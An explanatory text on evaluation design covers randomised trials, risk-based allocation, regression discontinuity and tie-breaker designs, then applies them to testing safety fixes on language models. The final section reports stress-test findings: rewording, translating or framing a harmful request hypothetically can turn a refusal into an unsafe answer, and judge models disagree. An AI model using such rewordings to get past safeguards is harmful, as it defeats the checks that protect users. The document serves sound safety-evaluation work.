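The objection to leaving extreme cases untreated is sometimes right. Streptokinase dissolves the blood clots that cause heart attacks. Lau and colleagues, whose work Joffe and Truog describe, combined the results of its randomised trials in date order. By 1977 the combined evidence showed that the drug was better than control treatment (p < 0.001). Researchers still enrolled more than 32,000 patients in further trials. If these trials split patients evenly, about 16,000 people having a heart attack went without a drug that worked. Regression to the mean could not have explained the drug's advantage, because the evidence came from randomised trials.

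Trials of ECMO for newborn babies in critical condition are a harder case. ECMO uses a machine outside the body to add oxygen to the blood. The doctors who ran the first trial expected 90% of babies to survive with it and only 10% with conventional treatment, so they used a method that increasingly assigned babies to whichever treatment was doing better. All eleven babies who got ECMO lived, and the one who got conventional treatment died.

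Many doctors were unconvinced by this trial because it had only one control. In a second American trial, 19 of 20 babies survived with ECMO and 6 of 10 without it. British doctors, who had not adopted ECMO and were dissatisfied with both trials, began a conventional randomised trial in 1993. Three years later, 54 of 92 babies assigned to conventional treatment had died, compared with 30 of 93 assigned to ECMO (p = 0.0005). The researchers closed the trial on the recommendation of its monitoring committee.

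It was right to stop the British trial, because about 26 more babies would probably have died for every further 100 assigned to conventional treatment instead of ECMO. People still dispute whether the trial should have started. In its defence, the earlier trials had only 11 controls between them, and the British controls probably got the care they would have received without the trial. The first team was right that ECMO worked but seems to have been far too pessimistic about conventional treatment, since 60% and 41% of the babies who received it survived in the two trials that followed.

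### Gifted children and scarce places

A disadvantaged child who misses a year of extra tuition is in no physical danger, but it seems unfair to pick out a promising child and then give the help to somebody else.

Suppose the education authority tests 10,000 children and can afford tuition for 100. It could take the 100 highest scorers, or it could shortlist the top 200 and draw 100 names at random, which gives every shortlisted child the same chance. Choosing by rank only partly rewards ability, because much of the difference between children near the cutoff is luck. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 and a test-retest correlation of 0.8, a child who scores three points more than another has only about a 61% chance of being the more able of the two.

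A medical precedent is the British trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, the earliest published randomised trial, which Austin Bradford Hill helped design. There wasn't enough of the drug for every eligible patient, and Hill saw a lottery as a fair way to ration it that would also produce useful data. Joffe and Truog note that he did not defend the trial by claiming to be indifferent between the treatments.

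A lottery would also allow the authority to evaluate the tuition programme fairly. With the figures above, we would expect the shortlisted children's scores to fall by about 7 points on retesting. Tuition that raised scores by 4 points would therefore look like a failure unless the authority compared the tutored children with those who missed out.

This defence holds only if places are scarce. An authority that could afford to teach all 200 children would need another reason to turn half of them away. A simple lottery may also be unfair if some children need the help much more than others. The authority could give those children a better chance in the draw, as long as it records each child's chance and adjusts for it in the analysis.

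### When a trial is acceptable but won't work

An ethically acceptable trial can still be impractical, most often because there are too few cases. The clinic's trial of 50 people and the Camden trial of 800 were both too small to detect a modest benefit reliably. The World Medical Association requires research to be likely to produce reliable knowledge, so it's hard to justify asking people to forgo treatment for a trial that probably can't answer its question. Several clinics could run one trial together to include more people.

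Controls may also get the treatment elsewhere. If a third of the clinic's controls start the diet on their own, the expected difference between the arms drops from 3 points to 2, and the trial needs 270 people in each arm instead of 120.

Spillover has the same effect. One remedy is to randomise whole medical practices, so that neighbours are less likely to be in different arms. But patients at the same practice tend to be alike, so each adds less information. With 20 patients per practice and a correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes, the trial needs nearly twice as many people as one that randomises individuals.

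Many people refuse to join a randomised trial because they already prefer one treatment. In a study of about 200 cancer patients, roughly 80% of those who joined a trial thought either treatment would suit them, compared with 14% of those who declined. Others leave after they are assigned a treatment. In a leukaemia trial, 18% of patients assigned to the standard treatment withdrew or switched early, compared with 2% of those assigned to the new drug.

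Researchers can let patients choose either treatment or a random draw, and base the main comparison only on those who choose the draw. This respects people's preferences, but it may leave few people to compare. In the first two ECMO trials, researchers randomised babies before seeking consent, then sought it only from the parents of those assigned to ECMO. The US National Institutes of Health judged this unethical in the second trial because the researchers kept important information from the other parents.

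### Asking less of the control group

If a proven treatment exists, researchers can give it to the controls. The expected fall still cancels out when the arms are compared, but the difference between two active treatments is usually smaller than the difference between treatment and no treatment. If standard dietary advice lowers scores by 1.5 points and the new diet lowers them by 3, the trial needs about 480 people in each arm to detect the difference. If both arms do equally well, both treatments may have worked or both may have failed. Researchers then need a placebo group or an earlier placebo-controlled trial to find out whether either treatment works, as the Institute of Medicine's *Design of Small Clinical Trials* (2001) explains.

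A waiting list gives everyone the treatment eventually, but its main drawback is that it limits the length of follow-up. Once the clinic's controls start the diet after a year, no untreated group is left for testing whether the benefit lasts or whether the diet prevents heart attacks ten years later. Controls who know they will soon start a diet may also put off changing how they eat, which would make the diet look better than it is.

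Staggered introduction suits programmes that can't take everyone at once. Suppose the clinic can start ten patients a month and picks the order at random. Each month, the evaluator compares those on the diet with those still waiting. Nobody waits more than four months, but the control group shrinks each month. By the time the first ten have had four months of the diet, only ten are still waiting, and comparing those two groups gives a standard error of about 3.7 points, compared with 2.3 for two arms of 25. The evaluator also has to compare patients within the same month, because more people are on the diet in later months and a general improvement in the town's health could otherwise look like an effect of the diet.

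Unequal allocation puts more people in the treatment arm. The table shows how many people the clinic would need for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect.

| Treated patients per control | Total needed | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 120 |
| 2 | 270 | 90 |
| 3 | 320 | 80 |
| 4 | 375 | 75 |
| 9 | 667 | 67 |

Treating two patients per control instead of one spares 30 people from being controls and requires only 30 more participants. Each further increase in the ratio spares far fewer, and the clinic needs at least 60 controls however many people it treats. Shifting the ratio during the trial, as the first ECMO team did, can spare more people if results come quickly and the effect is large. But it can leave too few controls for a convincing result, and the comparison becomes biased if later patients are healthier than earlier ones and the analysis ignores this.

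Stopping rules let a trial end as soon as the answer is clear. An independent committee looks at the results at planned intervals and can recommend closing the trial. The World Medical Association requires researchers to consider stopping or changing a study once they have conclusive proof of the outcome. The rules have to be strict, because each extra look is another chance to get a significant result by luck. Researchers who test a useless treatment at the 5% level at five equally spaced looks have about a 14% chance of finding a false effect. The British ECMO trial stopped at its fifth look, but its p-value is still only 0.0025 after multiplying by five to correct for the repeated looks.

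Early stopping also exaggerates the effect, for the same reason that high scorers' baselines are too high. Suppose the clinic enrols 240 people, looks at the results halfway, and stops if the p-value is below about 0.005. If the true effect is a 3-point reduction, about one trial in five will stop early. Their average estimated reduction will be about 5 points, because only trials with a lucky first half reach the threshold. Stopping early also shortens follow-up, so harms that take time to appear may go undetected.

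Committees usually keep interim results secret, because doctors and patients might abandon the trial if they saw one arm doing better. Freedman thought secrecy should be unnecessary if clinical equipoise justifies a trial, since early trends don't settle a disagreement among experts. Joffe and Truog observe that researchers who accept his principle still don't risk their own trials by disclosing interim results.

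All these arrangements leave some people without the new treatment for a while. When even a short delay could be fatal and there is good evidence that the treatment works, an evaluator may need risk-based allocation, which gives the new treatment to everyone above a risk cutoff.

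## Designs that treat every extreme case and still estimate the effect

An evaluator who must treat every extreme case can still estimate the effect by using data from untreated people below the treatment cutoff. Their scores show how follow-up scores depend on baseline scores without treatment. Risk-based allocation and regression discontinuity both use this relation without randomising anyone. A tie-breaker design adds a lottery for people near the cutoff but still treats all the most extreme cases.

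### Risk-based allocation

Finkelstein, Levin and Robbins (1996), in *Clinical and prophylactic trials with assured new treatment*, proposed risk-based allocation for cases where desperately ill patients refuse to be randomised. Everyone above a risk cutoff gets the new treatment, and everyone below it gets the standard treatment. Robbins and Zhang (1989), in *Estimating the superiority of a drug to a placebo*, had already shown that, under certain assumptions, researchers can estimate a drug's advantage even when all the patients at risk get it and nobody else does.

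The heart-risk clinic could run such a trial in five steps.

1. Staff set the cutoff at 66.4 before the trial starts. Everyone above it gets the diet and nobody below it does.
2. A year later, they retest all 1,000 people, not just the dieters.
3. The evaluator fits a line to the 950 untreated people. It should come out close to: follow-up = 20 + 0.6 × baseline.
4. The line predicts what the dieters would have scored without the diet. Their average baseline was 70.6, so the prediction is 62.4.
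5. The dieters actually average 59.4, so the estimated effect is −3.

The prediction is the same as one based on the test-retest correlation, but the evaluator doesn't need to know that correlation in advance. The slope comes from untreated people who took the same test in the same town over the same year. If a public campaign lowers everyone's score by 2 points, the untreated line also drops by 2 points, so the campaign's effect isn't attributed to the diet. The Institute of Medicine's *Small Clinical Trials* (2001) describes this as a major advantage over studies that compare patients with historical averages.

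The standard error is about 1.3 points, compared with 2.3 for a trial that splits the same 50 high scorers into two arms. All 50 get the diet, and the 950 others fix the position of the line quite precisely. To get this precision, the clinic must retest those 950 people, who did not get the diet.

### What the prediction assumes

The main assumption is that the relation between baseline and follow-up has the same form above the cutoff as below it. The clinic has no untreated people above 66.4, so it can't check this in its own trial.

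The Institute of Medicine acknowledges that this is a strong assumption but thinks researchers with enough earlier data on the standard treatment can justify it. It compares them to engineers, who can build a bridge because they know about gravity and the strength of steel. It also says that researchers can check the model against the trial's own untreated patients and that the standard error allows for the extrapolation.

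Neither safeguard works well if the model is slightly wrong. Suppose the true relation bends upward, so that untreated people score half a point above the straight line at baselines of 40 and 60, and two points above it at 30 and 70. A straight line fitted to the 950 would put the dieters' predicted average about 2.4 points too low. A diet that lowers scores by 3 points would then appear to lower them by about 0.6. The clinic would have only a 50% chance of noticing the bend in its data, and the standard error would not include this error, because it is calculated as if the line were straight.

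Adding a squared term to the equation would remove the error but would raise the standard error from 1.3 to about 1.8. An evaluator who has earlier records of untreated high scorers should use them before the trial to choose the form of the equation.

The design also requires people on both sides of the cutoff to come from the same population and meet the same entry criteria. If doctors admit only the healthiest high-risk patients, a line based on ordinary low-risk patients will predict outcomes that are too poor, and the treatment will look better than it is. Staff have to follow the rule, because exceptions for patients they worry about would bring back the selection that the rule is meant to control. Blinding is sometimes possible, with each patient taking one active treatment and a placebo version of the other, as long as patients can't guess their group from their own risk.

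For counts, Robbins's identity can replace the fitted line. An Institute of Medicine appendix shows how to apply it on both sides of the cutoff. At the 1,000 road junctions, the identity predicts 105 crashes for the 50 treated junctions and 840 for the other 950. The treated junctions had 90, which is 14% below the prediction. If the untreated junctions had 756, or 10% below their prediction, crashes would be falling everywhere, and the treatment itself would have prevented only about 5%. This assumes the general fall was proportionally the same at both kinds of junction.

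### The test on completed trials

Finkelstein and colleagues tested the design on three completed randomised trials. From each trial they kept only the data that risk-based allocation would have produced, from high-risk patients on the new treatment and low-risk patients on the standard one. They estimated the effect on the high-risk patients and compared it with the randomised estimate for patients at the same risk. They report that the two estimates were close in all three trials. The Institute of Medicine gives the figures for two of the trials.

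| Trial and measure | Randomised estimate (standard error) | Risk-based estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Cholestyramine: extra fall in cholesterol, mg/dl | 29.40 (3.77) | 30.76 (8.02) |
| AZT: infection rate on the high dose divided by the rate on the low dose | 1.290 (0.109) | 1.300 (0.147) |

The first trial randomised 337 people to cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, or a placebo. The high-risk group had cholesterol above 290 mg/dl. In this group, cholesterol fell by an average of 34.4 mg/dl on the drug and about 5.0 on the placebo. For the risk-based estimate, Finkelstein and colleagues fitted a straight line to the data from placebo patients below 290 and used it to predict that the treated high-risk patients' cholesterol would have fallen by about 3.7 mg/dl without the drug.

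The prediction was wrong by only 1.4 points, but this was partly luck. The standard error was 8.02, mostly from extending the line, so the prediction could easily have been wrong by 8 points. The result shows that the method can work in this setting, but it is too imprecise to rule out a moderate bias.

The second trial compared two daily doses of AZT in people with AIDS, the standard 1,500 mg and a 500 mg dose that researchers hoped patients would tolerate better. The high-risk group was the 253 patients with no more than 60 CD4 cells (a type of immune cell) per microlitre of blood. The 125 on the high dose had 296 opportunistic infections, or 1.63 per patient per year. The 128 on the low dose had 262, or 1.27 per patient per year. The low dose reduced the infection rate by 22.5%.

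To get the risk-based estimate, Finkelstein and colleagues used the 133 lower-risk patients on the high dose. They modelled the yearly infection rate as

R(X) = A × exp(BX)

where X is the CD4 count at the start. They then applied this curve to the 128 high-risk patients on the low dose and added up the results. The model predicted 340 infections on the high dose. The actual 262 on the low dose were 23.0% fewer, almost the same as the randomised result.

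The Institute of Medicine prints A as 0.541, but the total of 340 makes sense only if 0.541 is the logarithm of A. With that correction, the predicted rate changes by only about 7% between CD4 counts of 10 and 60. A nearly flat curve is easier to extend than a steep one, so this trial was only a weak test of the design's main assumption.

### Why the Institute of Medicine restricts the design

The Institute of Medicine says that researchers should consider risk-based allocation only where a randomised trial would be impossible. One reason is that randomisation doesn't depend on a model. The other is that it gives a more precise estimate from the same number of patients. Based on the standard errors in the table, risk-based allocation would have needed about 4.5 times as many patients to match that precision in the cholestyramine trial, and about 1.8 times as many in the AZT trial.

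The Institute's example of a suitable case is another breast cancer transplant trial, for women whose cancer had spread to at least ten lymph nodes. Researchers took more than seven years to enrol 982 women, and more than 15,000 others had transplants outside the trial during that time. If half of those women had joined the trial, it would have reached its target in under two years. The trial found no survival benefit.

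Under risk-based allocation, every woman with ten or more affected nodes would have had the transplant, and women with fewer would have had standard therapy. The Institute thinks this design might have reached the same conclusion much sooner. That is plausible, but the researchers would have needed to know how survival on standard therapy depends on the number of affected nodes, including above ten, and to apply the same health checks to the women with fewer nodes. Otherwise, the careful patient selection that made the early transplant studies look so promising could have biased this one too.

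### Regression discontinuity

Regression discontinuity assigns treatment the same way as risk-based allocation, and some researchers use the two names interchangeably. But risk-based allocation estimates the average effect on everyone above the cutoff, so the evaluator has to extend the line fitted to untreated people well beyond it. Regression discontinuity estimates the effect only at the cutoff, where treated and untreated people are most alike. Thistlethwaite and Campbell introduced regression discontinuity in 1960 (Owen and Varian, 2018, *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*).

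At the clinic, the evaluator fits one line to the untreated people and another to the dieters. If the diet lowers everyone's score by 3 points, the two lines are

untreated: follow-up = 20 + 0.6 × baseline

dieters: follow-up = 17 + 0.6 × baseline

At a baseline of 66.4, the untreated line gives 59.8 and the dieters' line gives 56.8. The jump of −3 is the estimated effect.

| Baseline | On the diet? | Average follow-up | Change from baseline |
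|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | No | 57.2 | −4.8 |
| 66 | No | 59.6 | −6.4 |
| 67 | Yes | 57.2 | −9.8 |
| 71 | Yes | 59.6 | −11.4 |

Scores fall for everyone in the table, including the people who weren't given the diet. But regression to the mean increases gradually with baseline, by 0.4 points for each extra point, while the diet's effect appears all at once at the cutoff. Between baselines of 66 and 67, the average fall grows by 3.4 points. Regression to the mean accounts for 0.4 points of this, and the diet accounts for the other 3.

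People who scored 66.3 and 66.5 had, on average, almost the same amount of luck in their baselines, so without the diet they would fall by almost the same amount. Linden makes this point when he recommends the design for cases where randomisation isn't possible. He adds that patients can't control their scores precisely and usually don't know the cutoff, so they can't choose which side they end up on.

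### The effect at the cutoff

The jump shows what the diet does for people who score about 66.4. It applies to the other dieters only if the effect is the same for everyone. Suppose instead that the diet removes 15% of each person's distance above the average. Regression discontinuity would then estimate the 2.5-point reduction at the cutoff, but the diet would lower scores by 3.1 points for the average dieter and 4.5 points for someone who scored 80.

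This figure is the most useful one for decisions such as whether to lower the cutoff slightly, which depend on how the diet affects people near 66.4. A clinic deciding whether to keep the diet for its very highest scorers needs a different figure, and would have to extend both lines to get it.

### Curves that look like jumps

If the true relation is curved, straight lines fitted on either side of the cutoff can miss the curve and create a false jump. Analysts used to fit a polynomial to all the data instead, but Owen and Varian explain that a simple polynomial may not fit well enough and a complicated one gives unstable estimates. Analysts now fit lines using only people near the cutoff, usually giving the closest people the most weight.

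The slight upward bend that misled risk-based allocation would affect the clinic's options like this.

| Analysis | Error caused by the bend | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based allocation, with a straight line | +2.4 | 1.3 |
| Regression discontinuity, with lines through everyone | +1.3 | 1.8 |
| Regression discontinuity, with lines through people within 5 points of the cutoff | Almost none | 3.2 |

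Over a short range, almost any smooth curve is close to a straight line, so the narrow window removes nearly all the error. But it leaves only about 110 of the 1,000 people, 34 of them dieters. With a standard error of 3.2, the clinic probably wouldn't detect a 3-point effect.

The cholestyramine and AZT comparisons are some evidence that relations like these can be regular enough to model. Predicting outcomes for everyone above a cutoff is harder than predicting them at the cutoff. But neither comparison estimated the jump at the cutoff, so neither is a direct test of regression discontinuity.

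### When people move across the line

The design fails if patients or staff can change scores to get someone treated. A nurse might think a patient who scored 65 looks ill and repeat the test until the patient scores 67. The people just above the cutoff would then include some who are sicker than their scores suggest. If a third of them got there this way, and they do 6 points worse at follow-up than others with the same initial score, the average follow-up score just above the cutoff rises by 2 points, and the diet's effect looks like −1 instead of −3. The full distortion would be larger, because the group just below the cutoff has lost some of its sickest members.

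A sign of this is unusually many people just above the cutoff and too few just below it. The best protection is to have a computer apply the cutoff to the first valid score, or to keep the cutoff secret until testing is over.

Another problem arises if the same cutoff triggers something else. If doctors also prescribe statins to everyone who scores above 66.4, the jump will measure the combined effect of the diet and the drugs. If one in five people offered the diet near the cutoff ignores it, the jump will shrink to −2.4, which is the effect of offering the diet, not of following it.

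### Randomising only the middle

In an experiment in Lanarkshire, Scotland, researchers tested whether a daily ration of milk improved schoolchildren's health. Some schools gave the milk to the children they thought needed it most, which may have been the best use of the milk but made its effect very hard to measure. Owen and Varian suggest that a tie-breaker design would have been a good compromise. The neediest children would all have got milk, the least needy none, and a lottery would have decided for the children in between.

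Researchers have used this design to study financial aid for students in Nebraska. The top-ranked students received aid, the lowest-ranked did not, and those in the middle entered a lottery. In the narrowest version, which Campbell described in 1969, only people who score exactly at the cutoff enter the lottery.

Suppose the heart-risk clinic has 50 places on its diet. It could give places to the 25 highest scorers, who all scored above 69.6, and draw lots for the other 25 places among the next 50 people, who scored between about 64.4 and 69.6. About 12 of the top 50 scorers would then lose their places to people who ranked slightly lower.

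The people who lose out in the lottery scored about 2.5 points higher at baseline than those who replace them, but much of that gap is luck, and their underlying scores differ by only about 1.5 points on average. If the diet works equally well for everyone, the lottery doesn't reduce its total benefit. If the diet instead removes 15% of each person's distance above the average, the total benefit falls by about 3%.

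Within the band, the evaluator can compare 25 dieters with 25 controls without assuming anything about the shape of the relation, with a standard error of about 2.3. Fitting separate lines to all the treated and untreated people gives a standard error of about 1.6 at the old cutoff, compared with 1.8 for regression discontinuity. For this clinic, a tie-breaker is only slightly more precise than regression discontinuity. Its main advantage is that the comparison within the band is likely to show if the lines are wrong.

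### How much precision a wider band adds

Owen and Varian worked out how precision depends on the share of people in the lottery, which they call Δ. They assume that half of all subjects get the treatment, that scores are spread evenly across their range, and that straight lines describe both groups, possibly with different slopes. Relative to a pure cutoff, the efficiency is

1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

An efficiency of 2 means the design needs half as many people for the same precision. The table also gives results for normally distributed scores, calculated from the formula for that case.

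| Share of people randomised | Efficiency, evenly spread scores | Efficiency, normal scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (pure cutoff) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| 25% | 1.36 | 1.17 |
| 50% | 2.31 | 1.64 |
| 75% | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| 100% (everyone) | 4.00 | 2.75 |

Randomising only a narrow band adds little precision. If scores are evenly spread, an evaluator has to randomise the middle 43% to get half the precision of full randomisation, and about the middle 70% to get 80% of it.

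A wider band also costs more if the people with the highest scores benefit most. In Owen and Varian's model this cost is proportional to Δ², so randomising the middle half costs a quarter as much as randomising everyone, while the efficiency rises from 1 to 2.31. They also derive the best width for the band:

Δ = √(1 − β/λ)

β measures how quickly the benefit rises with the score, and λ measures how much the planner values precise information for future decisions. If β is larger than λ, a pure cutoff is best. Planners seldom know either number, so Owen and Varian suggest choosing the narrowest band that gives acceptable precision.

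### Checking the 2.75-fold penalty

A pure cutoff design needs 2.75 times as many people as a randomised trial when scores are normally distributed and the cutoff is at the median. Goldberger derived this figure in 1972, and researchers often quote it.

A pure cutoff design needs more people because treatment and score rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. If r is the correlation between treatment and score, the required sample is 1/(1 − r²) times as large as when the two are unrelated. With a cutoff at the median and normally distributed scores, r² is 2/π, or about 0.64, so the sample must be about 2.75 times as large. If scores are evenly spread, r² is 0.75 and the sample must be 4 times as large.

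When the clinic treats only the top 5%, treatment and score are less closely related across the 1,000 people, with an r² of about 0.22. If parallel lines fit the data, this design needs only about 1.29 times as many people to estimate the effect as precisely as a trial that gives the diet to a random 5% of everyone tested.

No clinic would put random low scorers on a diet meant for people at high risk, so a realistic trial would randomise only among the high scorers. With 50 high scorers in 1,000, that gives a standard error of 2.3, while regression discontinuity gives 1.8 with separate lines fitted on each side of the cutoff. The cutoff design needs fewer people here for the same precision because the low scorers help to show what would have happened without the diet. This advantage disappears if the evaluator doesn't trust the lines and uses only people near the cutoff.

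The penalty can also be much larger than 2.75 when the relation between score and outcome is curved. Owen and Varian repeated their analysis with a squared term in each equation. By their formulas, a pure cutoff with evenly spread scores then needs 4 times as many people as full randomisation to estimate the effect at the middle score, and 49 times as many at the extremes. Randomising the middle half reduces these figures to about 1 and 5. A tie-breaker therefore helps most when the relation may be curved and the evaluator wants to know about people far from the cutoff.

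### Later work on tie-breakers

Owen and Varian found that when half of the people get the treatment and scores are symmetrically distributed, a more gradual scale of treatment probabilities is no better than using only 0%, 50% and 100%. They see an advantage in replacing 0% and 100% with, for example, 2% and 98%. Everyone then has some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated, so an evaluator can use methods that rely on the lottery alone, without assuming a straight-line relationship between scores and results.

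Most programmes for extreme cases treat far fewer than half of the people tested. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) shows that other designs can be clearly better when a programme can't treat half of the people or when scores are skewed. If higher scorers must never have a lower chance of treatment than lower scorers, there is always an optimal design that divides people into two groups by score and gives everyone in a group the same chance. Owen and Varian also considered randomising only the second-highest tenth, which cut the variance of the most important coefficient to about 60% of its value under a cutoff design of similar size.

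*Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021) examines the case where analysts fit local curves instead of straight lines. It notes that planners have to choose the band before they know which model will suit the results. Local methods favour tie-breakers because they are least reliable at the edge of the data, which is exactly where an evaluator using a pure cutoff needs an estimate. Other researchers have extended the design to programmes that combine several measurements, such as blood pressure and cholesterol, into a single score.

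### The designs compared

The table shows how many people the clinic would have to test for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect. In the randomised trial, half of the top 5% get the diet, and the clinic has to retest only the 240 participants. In every other design, 5% of the people tested get the diet, and the clinic has to retest most or all of the people it tested, unless the evaluator uses only those near the cutoff or in the lottery band.

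| Design | Who is untreated | What the evaluator must assume | Whose effect it estimates | People to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised control group | Half of those above the cutoff, and everyone below | Nothing about how follow-up depends on baseline | Everyone above the cutoff | 4,800 |
| Risk-based allocation | Only people below the cutoff | The relation below the cutoff continues above it | Everyone above the cutoff | 1,500 with a straight line, or 2,700 with a squared term |
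| Regression discontinuity | Only people below the cutoff | The relation has no other jump at the cutoff, and nobody manipulates scores | People at the cutoff | 2,800 with lines through everyone, or about 9,000 using only people within 5 points |
| Tie-breaker | Half of those in the band, and everyone below it | Nothing about the relation within the band, but the right lines for any wider estimate | People in the band, or all those treated if the lines are right | 2,200 with lines through everyone, or 4,500 using only the band |

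## Testing a fix on an AI model's worst failures

An evaluator testing a safety fix for an AI model can run the same case with and without the fix, so nobody has to go untreated for the sake of a control group. But the control is easy to skip, because the failures are already on record. The simplest test of a fix for a language model goes like this:

1. Run thousands of prompts or simulated scenarios through the model.
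2. Keep the ones where it behaved unsafely, for example by helping with a crime or lying to the user.
3. Apply a fix, such as extra training or new standing instructions.
4. Rerun the kept prompts and count how many still fail.

The kept prompts have a recorded failure rate of 100% only because the evaluator discarded the prompts on which the model did not fail. Similarly, every patient in the Camden trial had a recent hospital stay because the eligibility rules required one.

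Some of these failures were bad luck. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. There are too many responses for people to read, so evaluators usually have a second language model, the judge, label each one safe or unsafe. The judge sometimes mislabels a response. A prompt on which the model nearly always behaves safely can therefore end up among its worst failures.

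### How far failures fall with no fix

A prompt's failure rate is the share of repeated attempts in which the model behaves unsafely. Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 prompts whose failure rates follow a Beta(0.2, 1.8) distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is 0.2/(0.2 + 1.8), or 10%. Nearly half of the prompts have a failure rate below 1%, and about one in 20 has a rate above 50%.

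For prompts that failed k times in n attempts, the average underlying failure rate is

(0.2 + k) / (2 + n)

If the evaluator tries each prompt once, the model fails on about 1,000. Its average failure rate on those prompts is 1.2/3, so the unchanged model would fail on only 40% of them in a rerun. The prediction formula for heart-risk scores also gives 40%, using a population average of 10% and a test-retest correlation of one-third.

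Now suppose a fix halves every prompt's failure rate. The table shows what the evaluator would find under different rules for keeping prompts.

| Rule for keeping a prompt | Prompts kept | Recorded failure rate | Unchanged model, rerun | Fixed model, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed its only attempt | 1,000 | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| Failed both of two attempts | 400 | 100% | 55% | 28% |
| Failed all five attempts | 99 | 100% | 74% | 37% |
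| Failed at least one of five | 2,600 | 39% | 30% | 15% |

Under the first rule, the fix seems to cut failures from 100% to 20%, but the true cut is from 40% to 20%. A fix that did nothing would seem to eliminate 60% of failures.

Requiring five failures in a row takes fewer than 12,000 attempts in total, because the evaluator only has to retry prompts that have failed every time so far. But it leaves just 99 prompts, and the unchanged model would still pass about a quarter of the reruns.

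The evaluator also learns nothing about the 9,000 prompts that passed and were discarded. Their average failure rate is about 6.7%, so running them again would produce about 600 failures. The model's overall failure rate is still 10%, so these prompts would account for most of the roughly 1,000 failures in a rerun of the full set.

### How much the model's behaviour varies

The expected fall in a real test depends on how consistent the model and the judge are, and it can be close to zero. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sent each of 370 harmful requests five times to two models at temperature 0, a setting that removes nearly all deliberate randomness from word choice. For one model, 98% of the repeated answers still differed in wording, but the judge's safety labels never changed. With labels this consistent,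 an unchanged model would fail again on every prompt it had failed before.

People often use models at higher temperatures, where some successful attacks don't work a second time. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, assumes each response has a fixed probability of failing and estimates it by sampling the same prompts many times. The main comparison used about 90 prompts from a public safety benchmark, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. Models with similar scores after three attempts per prompt at temperature 0 could have substantially different failure rates under heavier sampling. Some of this variation doesn't concern safety, because Broadwater also counts gibberish as a failure.

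A model that consistently answers one wording of a request may still answer another wording differently. Zhou and colleagues also tested five models on the same 370 requests in four other forms: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe answer in at least one other form. The most dangerous form varied between models.

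Failures can disappear in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to about 55 of the original requests but to only about 24 in the mixed-language form. An evaluator who kept the 55 and retested them in mixed language would see at least 31 become safe without any fix. Part of that drop would be regression to the mean, and part would occur because this model is generally safer with mixed-language requests.

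### How much the judge's verdicts vary

For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and had a single judge model score the same responses under 12 versions of its instructions. The judge called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful, depending on the version. Two versions that had the same structure and both told the judge it was an expert, but were worded differently, gave 13.3% and 33.3%. If an evaluator picked failures with the stricter of these two and scored them again with the more lenient one, at least 60% would disappear with no change to the model.

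Most of the swing came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where the harmful share varied by 39.6 points. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. But in some of those categories, failures were rare enough for a small swing to matter. For chemical and biological requests, the harmful share averaged only 5.5% and varied by 4.3 points. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which instructions were right.

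High overall agreement between judges can hide disagreement about the failures. When Zhou and colleagues had a second judge from another company score 250 responses, the two judges agreed on 95.2% of them. One judge rated 21 responses unsafe and the other rated 19 unsafe. This implies that both rated the same 14 responses unsafe, so one judge rated a third of the other's 21 unsafe responses as safe. Most of the agreement was about safe responses, which an evaluator collecting failures would discard.

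When failures are rare, most of the responses a judge flags can be false alarms. If a model behaves unsafely in 2% of 10,000 attempts, and the judge catches every unsafe response but also flags 5% of the safe ones, the evaluator will keep 200 real failures and 490 false alarms. If the judge's mistakes are random, almost all the false alarms will pass on a rerun. If the judge makes the same mistake about the same prompt every time, they will keep failing until the answers change in some way.

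The way evaluators set up a test can also affect the result. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran 60,112 scored evaluations of six models, with the analysis planned in advance and the scoring blinded. A separate experiment on five models compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. Changing the format moved measured safety by about 5 points on bias and about 20 points on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so the gap doesn't show that the models themselves became safer.

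Gringras also tested models inside software that splits a task between several copies of the model and combines their answers. On the same sycophancy questions, this made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. These changes aren't random, so averaging over more attempts wouldn't remove them. An evaluator who finds failures in one set-up and tests the fix in another could mistake a change this large for an effect of the fix.

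### Running an unchanged copy

The remedy is to use the recorded failures only to choose prompts, and to measure the baseline again. The evaluator runs each chosen prompt through both the unchanged model and the model with the fix, using the same settings and at about the same time. The evaluator then shuffles all the responses together and gives them to the same judge, with the same instructions and without saying which model wrote each one.

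This comparison is better than the randomised control group at the heart-risk clinic, which relies on chance to make two groups of people alike. Here, both copies are tested on the same prompts, so the expected fall cancels out.

With the 1,000 prompts that failed their only attempt, one fresh attempt from each copy would give roughly these results.

| | Fixed model safe | Fixed model unsafe |
|---|---|---|
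| Unchanged copy unsafe | 290 | 110 |
| Unchanged copy safe | 510 | 90 |

The correct comparison is between the unchanged copy, which fails on 400 prompts, and the fixed model, which fails on 200. The 90 prompts in the bottom right look as if the fix made them worse, although it halved the failure rate of every one. They are chance results, as are many of the 290 apparent successes. If the evaluator ran the unchanged copy twice, about 180 prompts would fail only the first time and another 180 only the second. Running each copy once on each prompt can show that the fix works on average, but not which prompts it fixed.

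More attempts help with both questions. With 50 prompts and one attempt per copy on each prompt, the standard error of the difference is about 8.2 points, and ten attempts per copy would reduce it to about 3.1. With 1,000 prompts and one attempt per copy, it's about 1.8.
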